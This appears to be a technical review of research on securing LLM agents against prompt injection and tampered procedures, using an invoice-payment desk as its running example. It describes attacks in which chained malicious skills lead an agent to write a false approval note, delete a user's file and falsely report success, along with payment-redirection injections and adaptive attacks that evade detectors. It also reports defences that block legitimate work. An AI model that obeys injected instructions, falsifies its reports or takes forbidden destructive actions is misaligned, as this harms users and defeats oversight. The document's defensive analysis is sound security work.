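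The invoice desk can avoid much of this risk by using code instead of a model wherever code can read the information directly. If code takes the sender's address from the mail service and gives the model only the message, nothing in the message can change the recorded sender. The risk returns if the workflow uses a model to determine whether a manager has approved the invoice. A forged reply in the email thread could make the model output "yes", and the payment step would treat that output as reliable because it came from the company's own workflow.

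### Tampering with the procedure

Some attackers can change the procedure itself. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, using skills, the written instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. In their main example, a user asks for a summary of some files and says to keep the originals. The agent has loaded several malicious skills that work together. While following one of them, it writes a progress note saying that the summary is finished and, falsely, that an original file is approved for deletion. Following a later skill, the agent acts on the note and deletes the file, but the user still gets the summary.

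The attacks had four goals: sending data out, running outside code, deleting a file and falsifying the output. Across six models, they succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. The user might not notice an attack, because the agents often still did the requested work. With GPT-5.4, the agent's pass rate on the original tasks' checks changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average.

Dong and colleagues compared the full chain with three alternatives on two of the models:

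| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full chain, with a false approval in the note | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Same chain, but the note says the action is not authorised | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All the instructions in one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| One skill that openly states the harmful goal | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The false approval seems to matter a lot, although GPT-5.4 still took the harmful action in more than a quarter of attempts when the note prohibited it. Dong and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate a single cause. Changing the note to a prohibition removes the approval but also adds an instruction not to act, and putting everything in one skill also removes the note that carries information between stages. The attacker in the study could practise on copies of the tasks and revise the skills after failures. The success rates assume the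 agent already has access to the malicious skills, so a real attacker would first have to get a company to install them.

#### Why a note can't prove permission

Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on any agent that decides whether to act based only on such a note and what else it can see at that moment:

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

FA is the chance that the agent allows a forbidden action, and FD is the chance that it refuses a permitted one. P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of what the agent sees when the action is permitted and when it is forbidden. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

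If the attacker's notes look exactly like genuine ones, TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. An agent that refuses only 10% of permitted deletions must then allow at least 90% of forbidden ones. Checking that nobody has altered the note doesn't help, because the note was already false when the agent wrote it. The agent has to check the user's original request, just as the invoice desk has to check approvals in a record that only managers can change.

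Dong and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to distrust files written while following a skill and to compare them with the original request. This lowered the attack's success rate from 84.3% to 59.1%. But on 72 tasks with no attack, the share of checks passed fell from 86.7% to 56.3%. The model still made the final decision, and no software controlled its access to the deletion tool.

#### Written instructions and fixed code

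A skill is not a fixed workflow, because the model still chooses each action. Geambasu and colleagues say that natural-language instructions provide only probabilistic guarantees about control flow and data flow. For example, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 took the harmful action 84.3% of the time when the same instructions were spread over several skills and 17.4% when they were combined into one, though the handling of the note also differed. A coded workflow that summarises files and has no deletion step can't delete a file, even if a note contains instructions to do so.

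But code is no protection if an attacker changes the code. If someone edits one line of the invoice workflow so that it takes the account number from the email, it will do so reliably in all 50,000 runs. Sharing workflows between companies creates more opportunities for this, and Geambasu and colleagues list four threats to their proposed store:

- **Malicious injection:** An attacker tricks the system that builds workflows into producing one with a backdoor.
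- **Spurious requests:** An attacker exhausts that system's resources by requesting workflows that nobody needs.
- **Discovery hijacking:** An illegitimate workflow masks a trusted one, so agents looking for the trusted one run the wrong workflow.
- **Side channels:** Lookup times, or details that leak from users' original requests, reveal what other people are doing.

They have not tested defences against any of these. A company that keeps a single invoice workflow on its own systems would mostly avoid the last three, but it would still have to worry about a backdoor from the person or AI that wrote the code.

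Besides reviewing a workflow before release, a company can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version and refuse to run anything else. COBRA, the system described earlier that attaches data constraints to each branch of a plan, does this for descriptions of websites and tools. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* reports five tests in which an attacker changed a description after approval. Four of the attacks succeeded with the protection off and none with it on. A fingerprint can show that the workflow hasn't changed since approval, but not that the approved version was safe.

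### Checking values on the invoice desk

A deterministic check, which is ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, helps against false values when it compares them with something the attacker can't change. The closest experimental evidence comes from COBRA's benchmark, STEER-Bench. In 26 of its cases, the attacker changes a value but leaves the authorised action and destination unchanged. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a dual-model agent that committed to a plan before each run. They never succeeded against COBRA, but always did when the researchers turned off its limits on values.

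Another 33 cases test whether the system rejects a value that comes only from untrusted content. The attack success rate was 100% against the dual-model agent and 0% against COBRA. If a needed value isn't in the user's request or an authorised source, COBRA asks the user for it while writing the plan.

These scores don't count a false value that stays within the limits as a successful attack, because the benchmark requires the harmful action to violate the constraints in force. The attacker in the tests also knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it, unlike a supplier who deals with the same workflow all year.

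Suppose a supplier has a purchase order for $1,840. The workflow checks that the payment goes to the account on file, that the amount is within 5% of the purchase order, and that a second person has approved any payment above $10,000.

| False value | Account on file | Purchase-order match | Payment limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount changed to $18,400 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
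| Amount changed to $1,930 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Account number changed to the attacker's | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| False "approved" flag on a $6,000 invoice with no purchase order | Misses it | Catches it, unless the flag lets the invoice skip the match | Misses it |

The most obvious way to steal is to change the account number. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a bank task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill contains text meant to redirect the payment to an attacker. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes the same attack on a company's invoice assistant. It suggests having a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts, but adds that employees can't reliably check invoice details at scale. Paying the account already on file avoids this problem for most payments, because a person has to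 check only when a supplier changes banks.

The false "approved" flag is harder to deal with because companies often have a good reason to let approval override a rule. For example, a company might not require a purchase order for small repairs that a manager has approved. If the workflow accepts a model's report of that approval without checking it, an approved supplier can invent a $6,000 repair and get paid. The payment limit only caps the loss at $10,000 per invoice. To catch the false flag, code has to check the company's own records for the manager's approval of that invoice.

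Even a genuine approval may contain a false value. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which agents create cryptographically signed payment mandates. The signatures protect the execution of a mandate but not the reasoning that produced it. Likewise, if a manager signs a false total supplied by a model, the signature is valid but the amount is wrong.

#### What the checks miss

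The $1,930 invoice gets through because the company chose to tolerate small differences. A stricter match would catch it but would also send more legitimate invoices to a person. Other gaps are easier to close with more checks. A supplier could bill the same purchase order twice, and both invoices would match unless the code marks the order as paid after the first. A supplier could also bill for goods that never arrived, which the code can catch if the warehouse records deliveries.

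More code can't help when the record itself is false, such as when a thief has changed the account on file. If an employee has set up a fictitious supplier and written purchase orders for it, the supplier's invoices will match the orders.

Sometimes there is no record of the work to compare an invoice with. Suppose a real consulting firm has a $6,000 purchase order for "additional analysis" and sends an invoice. The account is right, the amount matches the order and the payment is below the limit, so the workflow will pay it whether or not anyone did the analysis.

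## Experiments on what restriction costs in flexibility

Restrictions that stop an attacker can also stop legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo understates this loss because nearly all of its tasks suit a plan written in advance. For example, an agent asked to pay the bill in a particular file can predict both steps (read the file, send the money) before it opens anything. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan appears to prevent little legitimate work.

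A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system never replans, and completes a share u of the tasks that don't require it. If a share r of all tasks do require it, the system's utility is

u × (1 − r)

Suppose a restricted agent completes 80% of the tasks that its restrictions allow. If the restrictions rule out 6 of a benchmark's 97 tasks, the agent completes 75% of the whole benchmark. If they rule out every task, as they do in the AgentDyn benchmark, it completes none.

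Li and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 60 tasks by hand, 20 each for shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Pairing the tasks with attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before opening a shared document, so a defence that ignores every instruction in outside content fails the tasks.

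### A payment that needs one more step

Several of AgentDyn's scenarios involve a bank that demands a one-time code for payments over $500. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an $800 bill saved in a file. An agent that plans in advance writes two steps:

1. Read the file.
2. Send the money.

The second call returns a message that the payment exceeds $500 and that the bank has emailed the user a code. An open-ended agent can open the inbox, submit the code and finish the payment. The fixed plan has no step for opening the inbox, so the bill stays unpaid. Removing tools that seem unneeded at the start can cause the same failure, because the request doesn't mention email and the agent may lose its email tool.

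A company might prefer this failure, because banks send such codes so that the account holder confirms the payment, and an agent that can read them can confirm its own payments. But AgentDyn gives no credit for stopping to ask. The agents often paused for confirmation at such points, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without it.

### AgentDyn's results

The benchmark includes four designs that restrict what an agent can do. Tool Filter uses a model to choose the necessary tools before the run and removes the rest. CaMeL commits to a program. Progent sets rules for which tools the agent may use and updates those rules during the run. DRIFT starts with a plan and constraints, then uses a model to decide whether to allow departures from the plan.

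The table gives results for GPT-4o, one of the four models in the main comparison, and for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Design | GPT-4o: utility without attack | GPT-4o: utility under attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Sonnet 4.5: utility without attack | Sonnet 4.5: utility under attack | Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 0.9% |
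| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Its 0% attack success rate is uninformative here, because a system that refused every request would get the same score. Tool Filter usually removed tools that were needed later. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and over a long run it eventually blocked almost all the useful ones.

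DRIFT did best of the four with most models, probably because it can change its plan. Without an attack, it completed 36.7% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 51.7% for the undefended agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 33.3% and 60.0%. DRIFT raised the completion rate of one weaker model, Qwen3-235B, from 23.3% to 36.7%. Three of the six researchers who created AgentDyn also developed DRIFT, but it still lost a lot of utility on their benchmark.

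Whether the added security justifies the lost utility depends on the model. With GPT-4o, DRIFT lowered utility by 23 points and nearly eliminated a 38% attack success rate. With Sonnet 4.5, it lowered utility by 43 points to reduce a rate that was already below 1%. However, these attacks all used one well-known template, which Li and colleagues think newer models have probably seen in training. When they wrote attacks to fit AgentDyn's scenarios, the rate against undefended Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. An attacker who could keep revising the attacks might succeed more often.

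The open-ended agents weren't very reliable either. The best failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and GPT-4o's utility under attack fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks with more than ten steps. These models date from 2024 to early 2026, so current ones would probably complete more. With only 60 tasks, each task changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between designs mean little.

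#### Keeping the freedom and adding a detector

An alternative is to leave the agent unrestricted and try to detect injections. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that achieved 48.3% utility and 0% attack success on AgentDyn, a far better combination than any of the four restricted designs.

But that result came from the same fixed template, and detectors can do much worse when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a model trained to recognise injections, on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of attacks that the benchmark had optimised against it. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, only Progent remained effective against the optimised ones. PIGuard also distinguished poorly between helpful and malicious instructions in AgentDyn, where agents using it completed at most 18% of tasks.

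### The case for replanning

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper mostly from NVIDIA, argues that general-purpose agents have to change their plans during a run. In one example, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales and plot the trend, but the planned request fails because the billing service has moved to a new address. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and switch to the new address, while an agent that can't replan would keep repeating the failed request.

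Xiang and colleagues think that writing a plan with a branch for each possible failure works for a few expected errors but not for a job like debugging, where each repair changes what goes wrong next. Attackers can also target the branches, as in the branch-steering attacks described earlier.

They argue that policies have to change too. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo roughly requires the recipient to come from the user's own request. If the user says "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" and the account to pay is on the invoice, the policy blocks a legitimate payment. But if the user asks to repay Joe for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, the policy permits payment of whatever amount an attacker has planted on the page.

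This is a good objection to using one payment policy for every request. It is weaker when a company writes a policy for one job, because the company can require the account to come from its supplier records and the amount to match a purchase order.

#### What replanning gives up

Letting outside content change the plan also lets an attacker's text change it, which Xiang and colleagues call a security paradox. They propose having a model judge each proposed change without reading the raw email or web page. The model would receive only a structured record of the task and the change, such as "replace the old billing address with this new one".

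They concede that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones difficult, and note that human assistants also fall for phishing emails. That seems a reasonable standard for a personal assistant that handles varied requests. It is harder to accept for an invoice desk that anyone can email every day, because an attacker who finds one change that looks acceptable could use it repeatedly.

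The paper explicitly excludes agents with predefined workflows and limited autonomy, and it recommends using ordinary programs wherever possible. Its figure of 6 tasks in 97 comes from AgentDyn. The two papers share an author, so they aren't independent evidence that AgentDojo is too easy.

If the billing service's address changed, the invoice desk's fixed workflow would fail on all 200 invoices that day. But an engineer could correct the address once, test it and restart the workflow. Replanning would spare the company a morning's disruption, but it would let outside content influence where the agent gets its billing data.

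### Planning to interrupt people less

A restricted agent doesn't have to fail when a rule blocks it, because it can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues measure how often this happens. Their main measure of autonomy is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 counts only tasks the agent finishes alone, while TCR@∞ allows unlimited help. Another measure is the total number of interventions across all completed tasks.

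They argue that earlier studies overstated the loss from restriction by comparing a restricted agent's TCR@0 with an ordinary, unrestricted agent's TCR@∞. Companies often require approval for every consequential action an ordinary agent takes, they say, so its TCR@0 is also low.

Their own agent, Prudentia, is the extension of FIDES described earlier. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the rules that the labels enforce, so it may read an untrusted email unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. Prudentia gives its model the rules and requires it to justify opening untrusted text and list what it will do afterwards.

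In one test, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. Prudentia opened the untrusted text without asking anyone, since no consequential action would follow. If a clerk asked such an agent to pay yesterday's approved invoices and summarise new supplier mail, it could make the payments first. If it read the mail first, every payment would need approval.

The table gives AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, and the second agent adds FIDES-style labels and rules without hiding untrusted text.

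| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Interventions on completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals, though it used more tokens. The benefit depends on the model's ability to plan. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more interventions than FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8) and completed fewer tasks alone (42.5% versus 50.3%). Both also completed fewer tasks than the basic agent when approvals were unlimited.

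In these tests, Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that broke a rule. They did not ask people to approve those actions, but assumed that a person would allow the legitimate ones and stop any attack.

### Tired approvers

People who get too many approval requests may start approving everything, as the CaMeL researchers warned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users before running commands or changing files.

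Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. To test this, the company replaced the text of one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

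An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check as a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and might be more careful with their employer's money. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a large improvement would leave many dangerous actions approved. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

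Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short setup command looks routine but doesn't show what the script it runs will do.

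*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, rather than trust. A company that gives its invoice agent more freedom because staff have approved its last 1,000 payments could be relying on approvals that staff gave without thinking.

Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that people have long ignored permission screens, and that with agents, this information may not be part of the action itself. A clerk who sees "Pay $1,840 to the account on file?" can't tell from the prompt whether the company has already paid the same invoice.

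#### Approving a plan instead of each step

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ways to reduce approval requests. One is to let the agent run without approvals inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Another is to have people approve a whole plan.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the requests. But they may often reject a plan because they wanted the work done differently rather than because they noticed a danger, so the difference is only weak evidence about security.

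With a fixed workflow, people approve the procedure once for thousands of runs. Someone who approved all 200 invoice payments each day would have handled more than 50 requests by mid-morning. Under a fixed workflow, that person would see only the exceptions.

### Which losses carry over to a repeated task

Neither AgentDyn nor the position paper measures how often real recurring jobs require replanning. AgentDojo's 6% and AgentDyn's 100% result from how researchers designed the tasks and are not estimates for an accounts department.

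Repetition should lower the rate, because people can revise the workflow to handle many obstacles after the first failure. The bank's demand for a code would stop the invoice workflow the first time it made a large payment. The company would then add a step to get the code from a clerk. Many of AgentDyn's other obstacles are similar: an invoice arrives as an email attachment, a site requires a login, or a download fails because a folder doesn't exist. CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence of how a workflow would perform after such revisions.

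Other obstacles remain unpredictable no matter how often the job runs. In some AgentDyn tasks, the agent has to follow whatever instructions a colleague has emailed, so nobody can write the steps in advance. AutoDojo calls a task "action-open" when the content the agent reads determines what to do, and "parameter-open" when the user names the action and the content supplies only the details.

Paying an invoice is parameter-open, since the action is always a payment. Attacks succeeded much more often on action-open tasks, where the action isn't fixed in advance, so much of the flexibility the invoice desk gives up is also the most dangerous kind. An action-open request such as "Please do what the supplier asks" should go to a person.

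### Counting the exceptions

For the invoice desk, coverage is the share of invoices that the workflow can process without a person. With 200 invoices a day, 90% coverage leaves 20 for staff and 98% leaves four. If each takes ten minutes, the cost over 250 working days is:

| Coverage | Exceptions a day | Staff time a day | Staff time a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1,667 hours |
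| 90% | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 833 hours |
| 98% | 4 | 40 minutes | 167 hours |

Raising coverage from 90% to 98% cuts the manual work by four-fifths, saving 667 hours a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how similar the 16 extra invoices are. Suppose eight of them lack a purchase order number. One new branch could send each supplier a standard email asking for it, which would raise coverage to 94% if the suppliers reply. If the other eight have nothing in common, the company would need a separate branch for each.

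Suppose also that a branch takes 20 hours to write, test and review. At ten minutes per exception, it has to handle 120 exceptions to save that much time. That would take less than a year for a problem that comes up every other working day, but ten years for one that comes up monthly, so the company should leave the monthly problem to a person.

An open-ended agent might cover more cases, but its mistakes are harder to find. In the invented test from the first section, the agent handled 92% of invoices correctly, or 16 mistakes in a day of 200. That is fewer than the workflow's 20 exceptions at 90% coverage, but staff wouldn't know which 16 invoices were wrong. Checking all 200 at two minutes each would take 6 hours 40 minutes, twice as long as handling the workflow's exceptions. The workflow can also make mistakes on the invoices it processes, so staff would have to check a sample of those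 too.

Higher coverage can make a workflow less safe. Supplier requests to change bank details may be common enough to justify a branch, but automating them would let a fraudster redirect payments by email. These requests should stay exceptions that a clerk handles, even if they take up much of the clerk's day.

People may not review exceptions carefully even when there are only a few. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If nearly every request to change bank details is honest, a clerk may also start approving them out of habit. Requiring the clerk to phone the supplier on the number already on file would help more than adding another "approve" button.

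The company can estimate its own coverage before it builds much. It could run a draft workflow on last year's invoices with payments switched off, count the invoices the workflow can't process, and sort them by cause. It would then know whether coverage is closer to 90% or 98%, and which new branches would raise coverage the most.

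## Prototypes that turn repeated tasks into reviewed code

Geambasu and colleagues only proposed having AI write the code for such workflows, but other researchers have built prototypes. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to the invoice desk. A model writes the workflow once, and ordinary code then decides which step comes next. If a step needs a model, for example to read an invoice, the code makes a bounded model call.

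Five of the nine authors, including both lead authors, work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system, so they have a commercial interest in good results.

### From a specification to a release

The process has eight steps:

1. A person writes a specification that lists the inputs, steps and rules. One rule for the invoice desk might be to pay only if the amount is within 5% of the purchase order.
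2. Software picks a tested template and ready-made modules for common jobs such as querying a database.
3. A model writes the business logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into the template.
4. Security scanners search the code for known kinds of flaw, such as passwords left in the text.
5. Other tools check the syntax and types. They would catch code that compares an amount with a supplier's name.
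6. The program runs on test cases in a sandbox, to see whether it finishes and handles errors.
7. Software compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.
8. If the program passes, the system releases it. If it fails a check, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

Read literally, the published pseudocode for this process moves on to the next check after a rewrite without repeating the one that failed, so a program rewritten after failing the last check would be released without being retested. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes a loop, but a company copying the design should restart from the security scan after every rewrite.

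None of the eight steps requires a person to read the code, but one of the paper's own examples shows why someone should. The sample workflow decides whether a health insurer should cover a drug for diabetes and weight loss. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's chart, and code approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and has already tried other treatments without success. The specification requires a check that the index is between 10 and 100, but the sample program omits it and checks a blood sugar reading instead. If the model misread an index of 28.0 as 280, the program could approve a patient who doesn't qualify. The listing is only an illustration, but a reviewer comparing it with the specification would notice the missing check, which tests on ordinary patients would not reveal.

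Generated code may also be harder to review. Trooskens and colleagues report that it had an average cyclomatic complexity of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of independent paths through the code.

### Results on function calls and invoices

The first test used 400 tasks from a public benchmark, in which a system has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs from a request in plain language. The compiled programs got 384 right, or 96%. The other 16 passed the syntax check and the trial run, and only the comparison with known answers revealed that they returned wrong values. To catch such errors, an invoice desk would need a good collection of past invoices with the correct decision for each.

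Trooskens and colleagues say that every program that passed their checks worked 100% of the time afterward. But this seems to refer to the same tasks they used in the checks, so it is weak evidence about how the programs would handle unfamiliar requests.

The second test used 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, from hundreds of vendors. It measured how often each system extracted the individual line items and key fields such as the invoice number and total. All the systems except plain code used Claude Opus 4.5. LangChain and AutoGen are widely used frameworks for building agents.

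| System | Key fields | Line items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain code (text-matching patterns) | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Compiled workflow with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% |

Plain code did worst on currency amounts (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%), which appear in different places and formats on different invoices. A company that wanted to process invoices without a model would need its suppliers to fill in a structured form.

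The compiled workflow read key fields no more accurately than a direct call, which is expected if the same model does the reading. Its accuracy is also too low for invoices to be paid without further checks. If the invoice desk needs three fields and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right on only 51% of invoices. The purchase-order comparison would stop many of the misread invoices, but staff would then have to handle far more than the 20 exceptions a day in the earlier example. Newer models and cleaner documents should improve accuracy.

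The invoice test ended after the system extracted the fields. It included no payments, so it doesn't show whether generated code makes the right decision after extraction.

### The break-even point

Writing a program costs tokens at the start and saves them on each run. Let G be the tokens needed to generate the program, A the tokens per run when a model handles each case directly, and C the tokens per run for the compiled program. After n runs, the direct approach has used nA tokens and the compiled one G + nC. The two are equal when

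n = G / (A − C)

On the function-calling tasks, G was 9,600, A was 552 and C was zero, so n = 9,600 / 552, or about 17.4. From the 18th run onward, the compiled program has used fewer tokens in total than the direct approach. After 1,000 runs it has still used 9,600 tokens, while the direct approach has used 552,000, or 57 times as many.

The invoice workflow calls a model for every invoice, so its C isn't zero. Trooskens and colleagues give no token count for these calls. If each extraction took 500 tokens, the break-even point would be 185 invoices, which the desk reaches on its first day. If each extraction took 552 tokens, the workflow would never save any.

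The formula also omits the cost of human review. Suppose review takes 100 hours at $60 an hour, or $6,000. At the prices the researchers assume, a direct model call costs about two cents. If a workflow replaced one such call per invoice and never called a model itself, it would have to process about 279,000 invoices to recover the $6,000. That would take a desk handling 50,000 invoices a year more than five years. If the workflow instead made one call per invoice and replaced an open-ended agent that made ten, it would recover the $6,000 after about 31,000 invoices, or seven and a half months. At this volume, better security and easier checking are stronger reasons to write the procedure down than saving tokens.

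### A score for the detector

The abstract of *Compiled AI* reports 96.7% accuracy on prompt injection. That figure is for a separate detector, a small model that screens text before it enters the workflow. The test had 30 inputs, and the detector apparently misclassified one. The test didn't run an injected invoice through the compiled workflow to see what the attacker could achieve, so the figure doesn't measure the workflow's resistance to attack. The test also didn't include adaptive attacks, which sometimes got past a similar detector in the AutoDojo tests.

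The security scan of the generated code did less well, missing 5 of 20 deliberately flawed programs. These misses may matter more than the detector's one mistake, because a flawed program that passes the scan will run on every invoice.

### People write the sequence and a model works inside it

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) have an expert write the steps, branches and checks as code, called a blueprint. A model works within the steps, for example by interpreting a customer's message, but never chooses which step comes next.

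The Alibaba researchers tested this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The system talks to a customer played by another model, uses a database and has to follow a written policy. Sometimes the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. In the blueprint, a "double check" step compares the model's proposed action with the rules and prompts the model to reconsider if necessary.

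With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blueprint system completed 77.0% of retail tasks and 56.0% of airline tasks, compared with 69.2% and 46.0% when the same model called tools freely. Qiu and colleagues report an average gain of 10.1 percentage points, based on an average of 67.7% for the blueprint system. But the two blueprint scores average 66.5%, so the gain is 8.9 points.

They also added the parts of the system one at a time to see which helped. They report that the coded structure alone added about one point and the double check nearly twelve, but the data don't support this. They say all the runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores with no added parts are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for GPT-4o, and the scores for structure alone are identical to those for the older Claude 3 Sonnet. Much of the apparent benefit of the double check may therefore come from switching to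 a better model.

Another part of the system combines several tool calls into one. In one retail task, this cut the number of calls from 11 to 2. A company could also give a combined tool like this to an open-ended agent, as with the restricted payment tool described earlier.

A later version of the paper gives a sense of how much work blueprints take to write. Three examples ranged from 87 lines of code, for handling leave requests, to 332, for diagnosing memory failures. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an AI agent, more than 90% passed within five rounds of discussion. To pass, a workflow had to succeed on a trial task and get a reviewer's approval, which is a much lower standard than an invoice desk would need. Some of the rest failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and the people in charge of the rules had to resolve the contradictions first.

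### A program that grows as it runs

Code can also control a workflow without fixing the whole sequence beforehand. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that loops, branches and stopping rules belong in code because a model will sometimes get them wrong. In the paper's example, a model summarising eight web pages may fetch one twice and skip another, while a three-line loop visits each page once. Even if a model got each such choice right 99.9% of the time, making five per invoice would give it only a 37% chance of processing a day's 200 invoices without a mistake.

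In this design, however, the program may use the model to choose the next stage and then call a function that makes further model calls. A reviewer can read every function but, unlike with the fixed invoice workflow, can't list every path in advance.

Each model call receives the full context of the functions that led to it, but only short summaries of calls that have finished. A model processing the fortieth invoice would therefore not receive the previous thirty-nine in full. An injected instruction could still end up in a summary, and Qi and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

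The researchers did test whether the design completes more work, using three categories of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system completed 93.5% of browser tasks, compared with 78.5% for the same model on its own on the public leaderboard. It completed 80.0% of tasks involving several applications, compared with 60.2%, and 100% of operating-system tasks, compared with 91.7%. The researchers scored their own system and didn't rerun the leaderboard entries. Their headline comparison, 86.8% overall against 80.4% for the best rival, is less reliable, because no weighting of the three categories can produce all the overall scores they list. The rivals' scores probably cover other categories too.

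### What software can check before a run

Trial runs reveal only the mistakes that show up in the cases somebody tried. In October 2026, Shanghooshabad (2026), in *FAOPs*, proposed an algebra for agent workflows, which treats each workflow as a function with declared inputs, outputs and tools. Software can then check certain properties for every possible run before the first one starts. The table applies the main checks to the invoice desk:

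| Requirement | Mistake it would catch |
| --- | --- |
| Each step declares at most one outside operation | One step both looks up the purchase order and pays |
| Every field a step reads exists on every path to that step | The payment step needs a match result, but one branch skips the matching |
| Each shared procedure has a single definition, unless somebody decides to keep two | Two copies of the 5% rule exist, and somebody has updated only one |
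| The workflow lists exactly the tools it uses | A step sends email, but nobody declared an email tool |
| Every loop and wait has a limit | The extraction step retries forever |
| Every branch can actually run | An earlier step makes the "second approval" branch impossible to reach |

The algebra also provides rules for rearranging a workflow without changing what it does. Two steps can swap places, or run at the same time, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Looking up the supplier and looking up the purchase order might meet this condition. But if marking an order as paid requires the payment reference, that step must wait until the invoice has been paid.

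The time limits for each step also add up to a limit for the whole run. If extraction is allowed three attempts of 30 seconds each, the lookup 5 seconds and the payment 10 seconds, a run takes at most 105 seconds plus overhead. The run is guaranteed to finish or report a failure within that time, but not to pay the invoice.

These checks cover what the developer declared, not the code behind it. If a developer labels a step as reading the supplier record but the step's code also changes the record, the workflow still passes. A workflow that takes the account number from the email also passes, because the email supplies a field of the right type. A person or a data-flow policy like those in CaMeL and FIDES has to catch this second mistake.

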